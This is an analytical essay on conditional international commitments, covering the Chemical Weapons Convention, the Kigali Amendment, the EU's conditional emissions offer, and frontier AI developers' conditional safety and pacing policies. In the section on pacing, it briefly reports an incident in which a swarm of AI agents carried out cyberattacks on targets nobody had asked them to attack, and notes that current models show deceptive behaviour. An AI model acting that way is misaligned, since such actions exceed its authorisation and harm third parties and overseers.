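Clinton needed at least 22 Republican votes and bargained for them. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he described the 28 agreed conditions as covering "virtually every issue of interest and concern" and promised to carry them out. Several of them dealt with the same fears as conditions 29 and 30 but applied after the United States had joined.

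Condition 10 required annual reports on which countries of concern were complying. Under condition 13, if a member's violations threatened American security, the president had to consult the Senate, seek an inspection and press for sanctions. If the violations continued for more than a year, he had to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued membership. Condition 14 barred the administration from letting Russia make its ratification depend on American guarantees to pay for destroying Russian weapons.

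On the day of the vote, Clinton also wrote to Lott about the two articles on sharing chemical technology. He said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries used those articles to spread chemical weapons in ways that endangered American security. Lott called the letter significant and was somewhat surprised that Clinton had agreed to such strong language. The United States could now join without waiting for Russia and withdraw later if other countries abused the treaty.

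The final resolution did keep one condition that required other governments to act first. It concerned the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their controls on chemical exports. Before completing ratification, the president had to certify that every member had officially promised to keep its controls. Clinton's letter reported that all 30 members had already done so. The administration could meet this condition before the deadline because the members were mostly friendly governments confirming an existing policy, whereas condition 30 required North Korea to give up a weapons program.

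Lott also wanted concessions unrelated to chemical weapons in return for his support. The administration agreed to submit changes to two other arms treaties to the Senate and to fold two foreign policy agencies into the State Department, as Helms had long wanted. Lott denied that this was a quid pro quo, but he called the issues "parallel" and listed the progress on each before announcing his vote.

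### What Russia and the other countries did

The United States and China both completed their ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 25, 1997. Russia's Duma postponed its decision the same day, citing "very difficult economic conditions" (RFE/RL 1997). According to the Jamestown Foundation, a deputy chairman of the Duma had already complained that the government would not say how much membership would cost. The Foundation still thought the Senate's action might give the Duma enough incentive to act.

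Russia ratified the convention on November 5, 1997, two days after Iran. Libya joined in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013, but North Korea has never joined, so Condition 30 would still be keeping the United States out. Condition 29 might have done the same, because although Russia ratified within about six months, it never carried out the 1990 agreement.

The timing fits Lugar's view that American ratification would bring Russia in, but does not prove that view correct. The Duma's stated objection was about money, and Russia also had its own reasons to want a seat on the new organization's council. Ratifying first did not work as well with START II. Russia ratified that treaty only in 2000, with conditions that the United States did not meet, and the treaty never took effect.

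Kyl and Helms were right to worry about cheating. In 2018 a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, one of the new group of agents that Mirzayanov had described. The British government blamed Russia. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the convention. But Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tons in 2017, nearly six years before the United States finished destroying its own. Keeping the United States out until Russia could be trusted would not have stopped the secret work on Novichok, and Americans would have lost their part in inspecting the declared weapons.

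### The Kigali Amendment and China's extra decade

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them to replace ozone-damaging chemicals that countries had agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap a great deal of heat. In October 2016, the protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to an amendment that would cut HFC production and use by more than 80 percent over about three decades.

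Some Republicans urged President Trump to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). President Biden submitted it in 2021. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it without opposition in May 2022, but CNN (2022) reported that some Republicans then grew wary of the terms for China, which the protocol classifies as a developing country.

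John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, said that the United States would be at a competitive disadvantage to China "for 10 additional years" (Wolfson, 2022, *Barrasso Scores Victory With Amendment That Prevents China From Receiving Preferential Status*). His figure matches the treaty's schedule, which required the United States to make its first 10 percent cut by 2019 and China by 2029.

| Year | Required US cut from its baseline | Required Chinese cut from its baseline |
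|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 0% (freeze) |
| 2029 | 70% | 10% |
| 2035 | 80% | 30% |
| 2040 | 85% | 50% |
| 2045 | 85% | 80% |

China also has a more generous baseline, because the treaty calculates it partly from the years 2020 to 2022, when Chinese production was much higher than a decade earlier. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Statement on the Passage of the Kigali Amendment* (2022) added that American taxpayers would subsidize China's compliance. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, had many other objections that a stricter schedule for China would not have answered, including higher costs for air conditioning and a loss of American sovereignty.

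Even so, the treaty was much closer than Kyoto to what the Senate had demanded in 1997. Every developing country that joined, including China, had to accept binding limits with dates. Byrd had said that their first steps could be modest as long as they led to a specific goal, and the Kigali schedule arguably did this, though it would not have satisfied Lott's demand for the same regulations at the same time. Since China would have to accept a limit, the Senate was now arguing about how long it could wait.

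### How the objection became an instruction

Two Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, proposed adding a declaration to the resolution of ratification that China "is not a developing country" and that the United Nations and other intergovernmental organizations should stop treating it as one, according to the Congressional Record. A separate condition instructed the secretary of state to propose removing China from the protocol's list of developing countries, but American membership did not depend on whether the proposal succeeded.

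Supporters of the treaty could easily accept this. One said he had "no problem acknowledging" that China should no longer qualify, and backed the addition before urging his colleagues to approve the treaty, according to the Congressional Record. None of the 96 senators present opposed the addition, the Utah radio station KVNU reported. The Senate then approved the treaty 69 to 27.

These two votes show how much disagreement a unanimous demand can hide. The 96 senators who wanted China reclassified split 69 to 27 on joining the treaty while China kept its status. With 96 voting, the treaty received five more votes than the 64 it needed. If the Senate had voted only on China, as it had voted only on developing countries' emissions in 1997, foreign governments would have seen another unanimous warning. The result does not show how many of the 27 opponents would have voted yes if China had lost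 its extra decade.

The United States formally joined the amendment on October 31, 2022. The protocol's members have not reclassified China, which still follows the later schedule. Wolfson's headline was therefore wrong to credit Barrasso with preventing China's preferential status. The Senate can set the terms on which the United States joins a treaty, but it cannot change another member's obligations. In the instruction, the Senate formally stated the critics' complaint, which satisfied some of them but was never going to satisfy the rest.

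In both 1997 and 2022, senators separated their demands on other countries from the decision to join, so Russia and China could not keep the United States out by refusing. For the chemical weapons treaty, they replaced a requirement that Russia ratify first with reports, sanctions and a threat to withdraw. For the agreement on refrigerant gases, they told the government to work within the treaty to change China's status.

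### Industry support and the law of 2020

American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours had developed substitutes for HFCs and stood to sell them abroad as other countries made the cuts required by the Kigali Amendment. The amendment also bars members from trading HFCs with nonmembers from 2033, so staying out would eventually have closed off export markets. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers both supported ratification, though the manufacturers' association had testified in 1997 that new limits on greenhouse gases would drive investment into developing countries.

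Congress had already ordered most of what the treaty required. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of December 2020 ordered cuts in HFCs, and the Biden administration issued a rule in 2021 to cut their production and use by 85 percent over 15 years, according to the World Resources Institute's *U.S. Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Phase Down HFC Emissions* (2022). In the Congressional Record (2022), a senator quoted the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that the law and the treaty covered a "nearly identical list" of gases on the same schedule. The Senate's vote would therefore have little direct legal effect at home, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022).

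This weakened Barrasso's argument about competition. Domestic law would require American companies to make the cuts whether or not the Senate approved the treaty, while China was still increasing its production. Rejecting the treaty would have left China's advantage in place and eventually added a trade restriction against the United States.

### Were these treaties simply cheap?

Both treaties were cheap for the United States, so it had little to lose if others refused. Their approval therefore doesn't show that the Senate can set aside a reciprocity demand whenever it chooses. The agreed conditions on the chemical weapons treaty capped the regular American contribution at $25 million a year. Opponents expected much higher costs for business, and a newspaper editorial in the Congressional Record cited an estimate by Kyl of nearly $1 billion a year. Even that was less than 1 percent of the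 $175 billion a year that one economist predicted for Kyoto.

Who bore the costs probably mattered as well. Chemical and refrigerant manufacturers, the companies most directly affected by these treaties, expected to lose business if the United States stayed out, whereas coal companies and the railroads that served them expected to lose business if it joined Kyoto. Adding language about China's status to a resolution would not have changed that.

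The fact that the treaties required little new action does not fully explain their approval. Thirty-four senators still wanted to wait for Russia, although the American stockpile was going to be destroyed anyway, and 27 rejected a refrigerant treaty that required little beyond existing law. The treaties added little partly because Congress had already acted. It ordered the destruction of old chemical weapons before Russia had agreed to a ban, and it ordered cuts in HFCs four years before China's limits began. By the time the treaties reached the floor, the United States had already accepted most of the burden, and senators were mainly deciding whether to gain the benefits of membership.

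The Senate had no comparable starting point for Kyoto. No American law limited carbon dioxide in 1997, and a 2003 bill to limit it received only 43 votes.

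## The European Union's conditional offer of a 30 percent cut

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union's member states agreed to cut emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, and offered to cut them by 30 percent if others joined in. Congress's orders to destroy old chemical weapons and cut HFCs were also unconditional, but the EU announced its unconditional commitment and its conditional offer together as one negotiating position.

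In the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007), the record of their summit, EU leaders made "a firm independent commitment to achieve at least a 20% reduction," to hold until governments concluded a global agreement for the years after 2012. They endorsed a 30 percent cut as the EU's contribution to that agreement, "provided that other developed countries commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and that "economically more advanced developing countries" committed themselves to "contributing adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities." These conditions were much milder than the Senate's 1997 demand, because they left out the poorer developing countries and did not require the more advanced ones to accept a scheduled limit on emissions.

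The leaders hoped to persuade by example as well as by bargaining. Stavros Dimas, the EU's environment commissioner, hoped that an unconditional cut would "set an example" and win over the Americans and others, according to Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, wanted to "inspire and convince partners outside of Europe," as the journalists' consortium ICIJ reported.

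### How the 20 percent became law

Two laws passed in 2009 put the 20 percent cut into effect. A revised directive on emissions trading capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry, with the cap falling to 21 percent below 2005 levels by 2020. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 406/2009/EC* (2009) covered most other sources, such as road transport, heating, farming and waste, and required an overall cut of 10 percent. It gave each member state its own limit for 2020, ranging from 20 percent below 2005 emissions for the richest countries to 20 percent above for the poorest. A country that exceeded its allocation in one year had 1.08 times the excess deducted from its allocation for the next.

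The 30 percent cut required further legislation. Under Article 8 of the decision, the EU first had to sign an international agreement that required it to cut emissions by more than 20 percent. Within three months, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, would report on what other countries had promised and on the risks to European industry. It would then propose legislation "if appropriate," which the European Parliament and the national ministers would have to pass. A foreign government that did everything the EU asked would therefore have had to trust European politicians to vote for the extra cut afterward. The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 produced no treaty, so this process never began.

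### What counted as comparable and adequate

The EU kept the offer open in the pledge it submitted after Copenhagen, according to BusinessGreen's *EU to stick with 30 per cent conditional carbon target*. Four months later, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) concluded that the conditions were "clearly not met." The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament had already disagreed in December 2009. Its press release *Summit fails to reclaim EU lead role in climate policy* complained that many countries had recently improved their positions and that Europe was still refusing to move.

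The two sides had no agreed test to settle this. The leaders had not said whether "comparable" referred to percentages, costs or emissions per person, or from which year countries should count. President Obama's offer at Copenhagen was a cut of 17 percent from 2005, which is only about 4 percent from 1990. The EU's firm target was 20 percent from 1990, or about 14 percent from 2005. The American offer was therefore larger than the European one when measured from 2005, but only a fifth as large when measured from 1990. Öko-Institut's *Klimaregime nach 2012*, a German study of the Copenhagen pledges, had to compare them against a range of socio-economic indicators to examine what would count as a comparable effort.

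The word "adequately" was even vaguer. The Commission thought developing countries as a group should bring their emissions to 15 to 30 percent below forecast levels by 2020, but the leaders never wrote this figure into the offer. It would also have been an awkward test, because a country could meet it more easily by forecasting higher emissions, and it did not divide the effort between China, India and the rest.

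Like Clinton's 1997 demand for meaningful participation, the offer left other governments unsure what would be enough and let the EU reject almost any pledge as insufficient.

### The recession and the division among member states

The financial crisis made the EU's unconditional 20 percent target much easier to reach. Emissions from the companies in the trading system fell by 11.6 percent in 2009, and the EU's total was by then about 14 percent below 1990. In 2008 the Commission had expected the 20 percent target to cost at least €70 billion a year by 2020. Two years later it lowered that estimate to €48 billion and put the cost of a 30 percent cut at €81 billion. The 30 percent cut would therefore cost at most €11 billion a year more than the EU had been prepared to spend on the 20 percent target.

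Some governments took this as a reason to go further without waiting for anyone, while others pointed out that companies had less money to invest. Skovgaard (2014), in *EU Climate Policy after the Crisis*, describes a deep division from 2009 to 2011 between supporters of a higher target and opponents of any increase, and finds that the crisis widened it because supporters saw climate policy as good for growth and opponents saw it as harmful. The environmental group Bellona (2010) reported that Germany, Poland and Italy led the opposition in May 2010. Connie Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, wanted the EU to adopt the higher target eventually but said the immediate priority was handling the crisis.

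Poland, which relied heavily on coal, was the most persistent opponent. In June 2011, a week before it took over the EU's rotating presidency, it blocked a compromise of 25 percent (BusinessGreen's *Poland blocks deeper EU emissions cuts*). The European Parliament also lacked the votes for 30 percent (Resources' *EU rejects 30% emissions cut*). The following year Denmark, then holding the presidency, dropped the 25 percent figure, hoping for agreement on later milestones. Poland refused those too, according to the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe. Poland would accept a single target for 2050, but wanted each country to decide how to get there (Energi og Klima's *The EU*).

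These arguments were about whether to make a deeper cut without a global deal, so they do not prove that Poland would have refused 30 percent if the United States and China had met the condition, but they make it doubtful that Poland would have accepted. Limits abroad would have protected Polish factories from foreign competitors but not helped Polish coal mines, which were in a similar position to the American coal railroads in 1997. Like the Senate's 95 votes, the leaders' unanimous offer of 2007 gave other countries little indication of how many leaders would support the extra cut when the time came.

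Leakage was a weaker reason to wait than opponents suggested. The Commission estimated that if the EU went to 30 percent while others kept to their lowest pledges, output of metals, chemicals and other energy-intensive goods would fall by about another 1 percent. It assumed that these industries would keep receiving free emission allowances. *The impact of the unilateral EU commitment*, a study that simulated the world economy under different European strategies, found negligible leakage.

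### When a conditional promise can move others

In a 2012 article in the *International Political Science Review*, the Norwegian political scientists and economists Arild Underdal, Jon Hovi, Steffen Kallbekken and Tora Skodvin examined whether the EU's offer gave the United States, China, India or Japan a reason to cut emissions more. According to the *Annual Report 2012* of CICERO, the Oslo climate research institute where the work was done, European cuts would make it cheaper for the others to reduce their emissions, but the extra ten percentage points were too small to bring about substantial new commitments.

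If the EU will do more only when others do more, a country that cuts its emissions gets the benefit of both its own cut and Europe's extra one. How much this matters depends on how much the EU adds in return for a given effort by other countries (the "exchange rate") and on whether those countries believe the EU will do what it says.

The EU was offering a small extra cut relative to what it asked for in return. Ten percent of its 1990 emissions was about 560 million tons a year, or roughly 1 percent of the world total in 2020. China's emissions were growing by about that much each year at the time. The Commission expected only half of the extra cut to take place in Europe. Companies would cover the rest with allowances left over from the recession and credits from projects abroad. Using the leftover allowances would not have reduced emissions anywhere.

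Such an offer can do little, as the invented numbers used earlier illustrate. Suppose that restraint brings a country a benefit of 3, and that Europe's extra step would be worth 0.2 to it. The offer can change the country's decision only if restraint costs it between 3 and 3.2. If the cost is lower, the country will act anyway, and if it is higher, the country will refuse anyway. *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre, 2013) applies the same standard to rewards in general. A reward is big enough only if a would-be free rider would rather contribute and receive it than do neither.

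Doubts about the offer's credibility shrink the range further. Suppose the country thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the EU will take the extra step if others meet its terms, and a 20 percent chance that it will do so even if they don't. Meeting the terms then raises the chance by 40 percentage points, so the offer is worth 0.08 instead of 0.2. The quarrel inside the EU narrowed the gap between the two probabilities. Poland's resistance made it less likely that the EU would keep its promise, and the campaign for a unilateral 30 percent cut gave other countries some hope of getting the cut without meeting the terms. This calculation still overstates the offer's value, because it assumes that one country could meet the condition by itself. Japan could have done everything the EU wanted and still received nothing if the United States had refused.

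The other two findings concern politics more than the exchange rate. India and other large developing countries insisted that governments share the cost according to principles such as historical responsibility and the right to development, so a better rate might not have been enough for them. In both the United States and the EU, the industries that expect to lose from climate policy are well organized, so a government may be unable to accept a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. Underdal and his colleagues concluded that a major party's conditional commitment could influence others, but only in favorable circumstances.

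A laboratory experiment later supported part of this analysis. Helland's *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* reports that followers contributed more when a leader's conditional promise was credible and when it made a substantial difference to their welfare. Both effects appeared only if the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. Governments are probably harder to persuade than the players in the experiment, who had no coal industry or parliament to satisfy.

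### What the floor preserved

The offer does not seem to have changed any government's position. Curtin writes in *The Copenhagen Conference* that the EU was "marginalised at Copenhagen." The accord did not reflect what the EU had asked for. The United States did not raise its own target to obtain the extra European cut.

The laws behind the 20 percent target stayed in force regardless. In 2020 the emissions of the EU's 27 remaining members were about 31 percent below their 1990 level. The pandemic accounts for part of that drop, but emissions had already fallen by about a quarter by 2019, roughly the domestic cut that the Commission had expected a 30 percent target to require. Europe therefore made most of the extra cut it had offered conditionally, without getting anything in return.

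Part of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe in the 1990s, and part from the recession, rather than from the unconditional 20 percent target. In 2010 the Commission worried that this target had become too easy to drive much new investment. But the trading system and the national limits survived the failure at Copenhagen because they did not depend on an agreement there. If the whole 30 percent cut had been conditional, opponents of climate policy could have cited that failure as a reason to do nothing.

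The EU lost some leverage because other countries could count on two-thirds of its cut whatever they did, which left only a third to bargain with. Making all 30 points conditional would have tripled the amount at stake, to about 3 percent of world emissions. But the EU would then have had to threaten to abandon policies that its leaders wanted for other reasons, including lower imports of oil and gas, and few governments would have believed the threat. The EU was right to give up a weak threat in return for a fairly secure policy.

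The unconditional floor may also have been the more persuasive part of the package. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments with the public in ten high-emitting countries, in which only other governments' unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy at home. This fits Dimas's hope of leading by example, but greater public support does not guarantee a change in policy, and Europe's example had no visible effect on the United States in 2009.

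Some researchers want to improve conditional offers rather than abandon them. Harstad (2022) notes that under the Paris Agreement countries choose their own cuts without making them conditional on other countries' cuts. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) see this as a weakness. Their paper, *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, proposes binding commitments that depend on each other. For example, one country could bind itself to cut 20 percent in any case and 30 percent if a second country cuts at least 20. The second could bind itself to 10 percent in any case and 20 percent if the first cuts at least 30. Both larger cuts could then take effect together, and neither country would have to go first. This works only if the terms are numbers that anyone can check and the commitments need no further vote, and the EU's 2007 offer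 met neither condition.

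## AI companies that would slow down if rivals did

The companies building the most capable AI models face a problem much like the one governments faced over emissions. A company that trains its models more slowly or tests them for longer loses time and customers, while everyone benefits if AI causes no catastrophe. Several of these companies have made their restraint depend on what other developers do. Some of their policies let them use weaker safeguards if rivals lack strong ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it would slow down if its rivals did.

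### Permission to use weaker safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. A new clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

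The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds less risk once people can already use the first. That is plausible for a danger such as weapons advice, where a user refused by one company can go to another. However, OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself, and it only has to stay somewhat more careful than the rival that prompted the change. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could relax.

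The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. The company described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It could therefore cite its rivals' inaction as a reason never to introduce a protection, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model.

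Anthropic was stricter at first. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

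Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment altogether. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

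Anthropic's claim is stronger than the one Byrd made about emissions. Leakage usually cancels only part of the benefit of a country's emission limit, but according to Anthropic, a lone pause could leave the world less safe than no pause. If that is right, a company that cares only about safety would refuse to pause alone, so outsiders can't infer from its refusal whether it would join a general pause.

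Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen." OpenAI has to confirm a rival's behavior before it relaxes a requirement, but Anthropic gave up its commitment because it thought such behavior was likely. Anthropic's promises fall furthest short of its recommendations to the industry when the systems are most advanced. It expects to meet its recommendation continuously for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends security against even well-resourced attackers and a strong argument that the models will not cause a catastrophe by themselves. Its own plan for these models is to do ambitious security research, keep full records of its AI development, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish reports. It broadly expects to lead the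 industry but does not guarantee that such models will be safe.

### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

An appendix to the February policy describes three situations in which competitors' progress or safeguards would affect what Anthropic does. "Highly capable" models are those that could greatly accelerate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
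| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, although that is the case the company says it is worried about. Because the second commitment requires evidence about every competitor, one careless company can prevent it from taking effect. The Senate rejected a condition with the same weakness when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention.

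The first commitment depends on a lead that Anthropic may never have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A pseudonymous critic expects the company's lead to be less than a month when it needs one (CA23, 2026, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*). If that is right, a delay that lasts only as long as the lead would end within weeks.

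Anthropic revised the policy four times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps an appendix of competitor commitments but redefines "highly capable," the term on which both of February's promises to delay depend. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Since July 8, Anthropic's models qualify if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also qualify if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and further acceleration is likely.

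In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, a year's progress would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic now compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If progress had already sped up after 2024 for other reasons, the new test would be harder to meet than the old one, and the promised delays would begin later. The alternative criterion, that AI could replace the whole research staff, could make the delays begin earlier, since it could apply even if progress had not doubled.

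### From a verified pause to pacing

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system designing and developing its own successor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) describes how the essay raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Anthropic said it would expect to pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same.

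Unlike the February appendix, this statement was about stopping work, and it came closer to "we will if you will." But "expect to" is weaker than a promise to pause, and the company did not say how many developers had to stop or what evidence it would accept. Like the EU's offer of a 30 percent cut, the statement left others unsure what would be enough.

In September, Amodei set out a fuller plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Unlike a pause, pacing, as he uses the word, lets training continue but gives companies enough time to make each model safe and lets outside evaluators confirm that they have.

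He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. That sounds like an early stage of what the July definition describes. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

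Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because companies would not have known how to use the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show such behavior, and he argued that even an extra year or two of studying it could greatly reduce the risk.

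His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

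Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. It cannot complete the other two steps alone, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies would need government support. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while they kept their commercial position and the United States kept its lead, which is what a sincere party facing moderate losses would argue.

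*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed that Congress require much of this by law. The bill would make companies assess the risks of new models, submit the models to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI, and let the government set the pace of frontier AI development. No American company would have to slow down first, since the law would make all of them slow down together.

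The same essay casts some doubt on the June statement about a pause. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. A verified pause that included China would address only the first reason, so the other two would still count against pausing even if every rival had stopped.

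The two statements do not strictly contradict. A company can consider a pause undesirable and still prefer to join one if everyone else has. Amodei also added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But his arguments support an offer to slow down much better than an offer to stop.

### What Anthropic does without waiting

Besides the evaluators, Anthropic announced two measures in November that do not depend on what its rivals do. Together, the three are an unconditional minimum, like the EU's 20 percent emissions cut.

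Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, though they do not slow development by themselves. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a post of October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it had given embedded access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its February policy required strong evidence about competitors, which a company that trains its models in secret cannot easily provide. If every frontier company admitted evaluators, each could better tell whether the others were keeping their promises.

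The second measure is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, according to Lotz. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days in the law he proposed, which a government agency could extend.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The security work protects the model's weights, which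 are numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates for two milestones: AI that could do all the research that improves AI and, later, AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

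| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for all companies | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are uncertain and rest on generous assumptions. For the 14-day estimate, the group assumed that the company would keep the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, not just for a trial. For the longer wait, it assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every model improvement, however small.

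Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results from a separate calculation with the same group's model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, they found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They attributed the modest effect to researchers continuing to use the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Even the 126-day delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

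The six-week training delay has the smallest estimated effect. The AI Futures Project calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it further.

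Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial." He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was comparing it with the distance between competitors and Lifland with the time left before AI becomes dangerous. A company that leads by three months loses half its lead by waiting six weeks, but the world gains almost nothing if the rest of the industry carries on. That is a good reason for a company to want a reciprocal arrangement. It also makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to accept a competitive disadvantage than of progress toward a slower industry.

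### The other companies and the antitrust obstacle

Other developers have responded more readily to the request for evaluators than to the request for a slowdown. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations will publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic had taken this step unconditionally two months earlier. Its example may have helped, but by then the White House had also given OpenAI a reason to act by recommending similar steps to the whole industry.

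OpenAI appears sympathetic to slowing down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section titled "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace." By September, the leaders of Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had also voiced some support for a slowdown, according to people who sued them for doing so. None of the three companies is known to have matched the 14-day wait or delayed a training run in response to Anthropic.

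That lawsuit concerned antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because buyers then pay more or get less. A joint decision to release weaker models or delay releases could look like such an agreement. Good intentions are not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

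Even a conditional offer can carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, of using a public call with investors to tell its main rival the terms on which it would stop competing on price. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not agreed to anything. A chief executive who announces that his company will slow down if three named competitors do makes a similar statement, though for a very different purpose.

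On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

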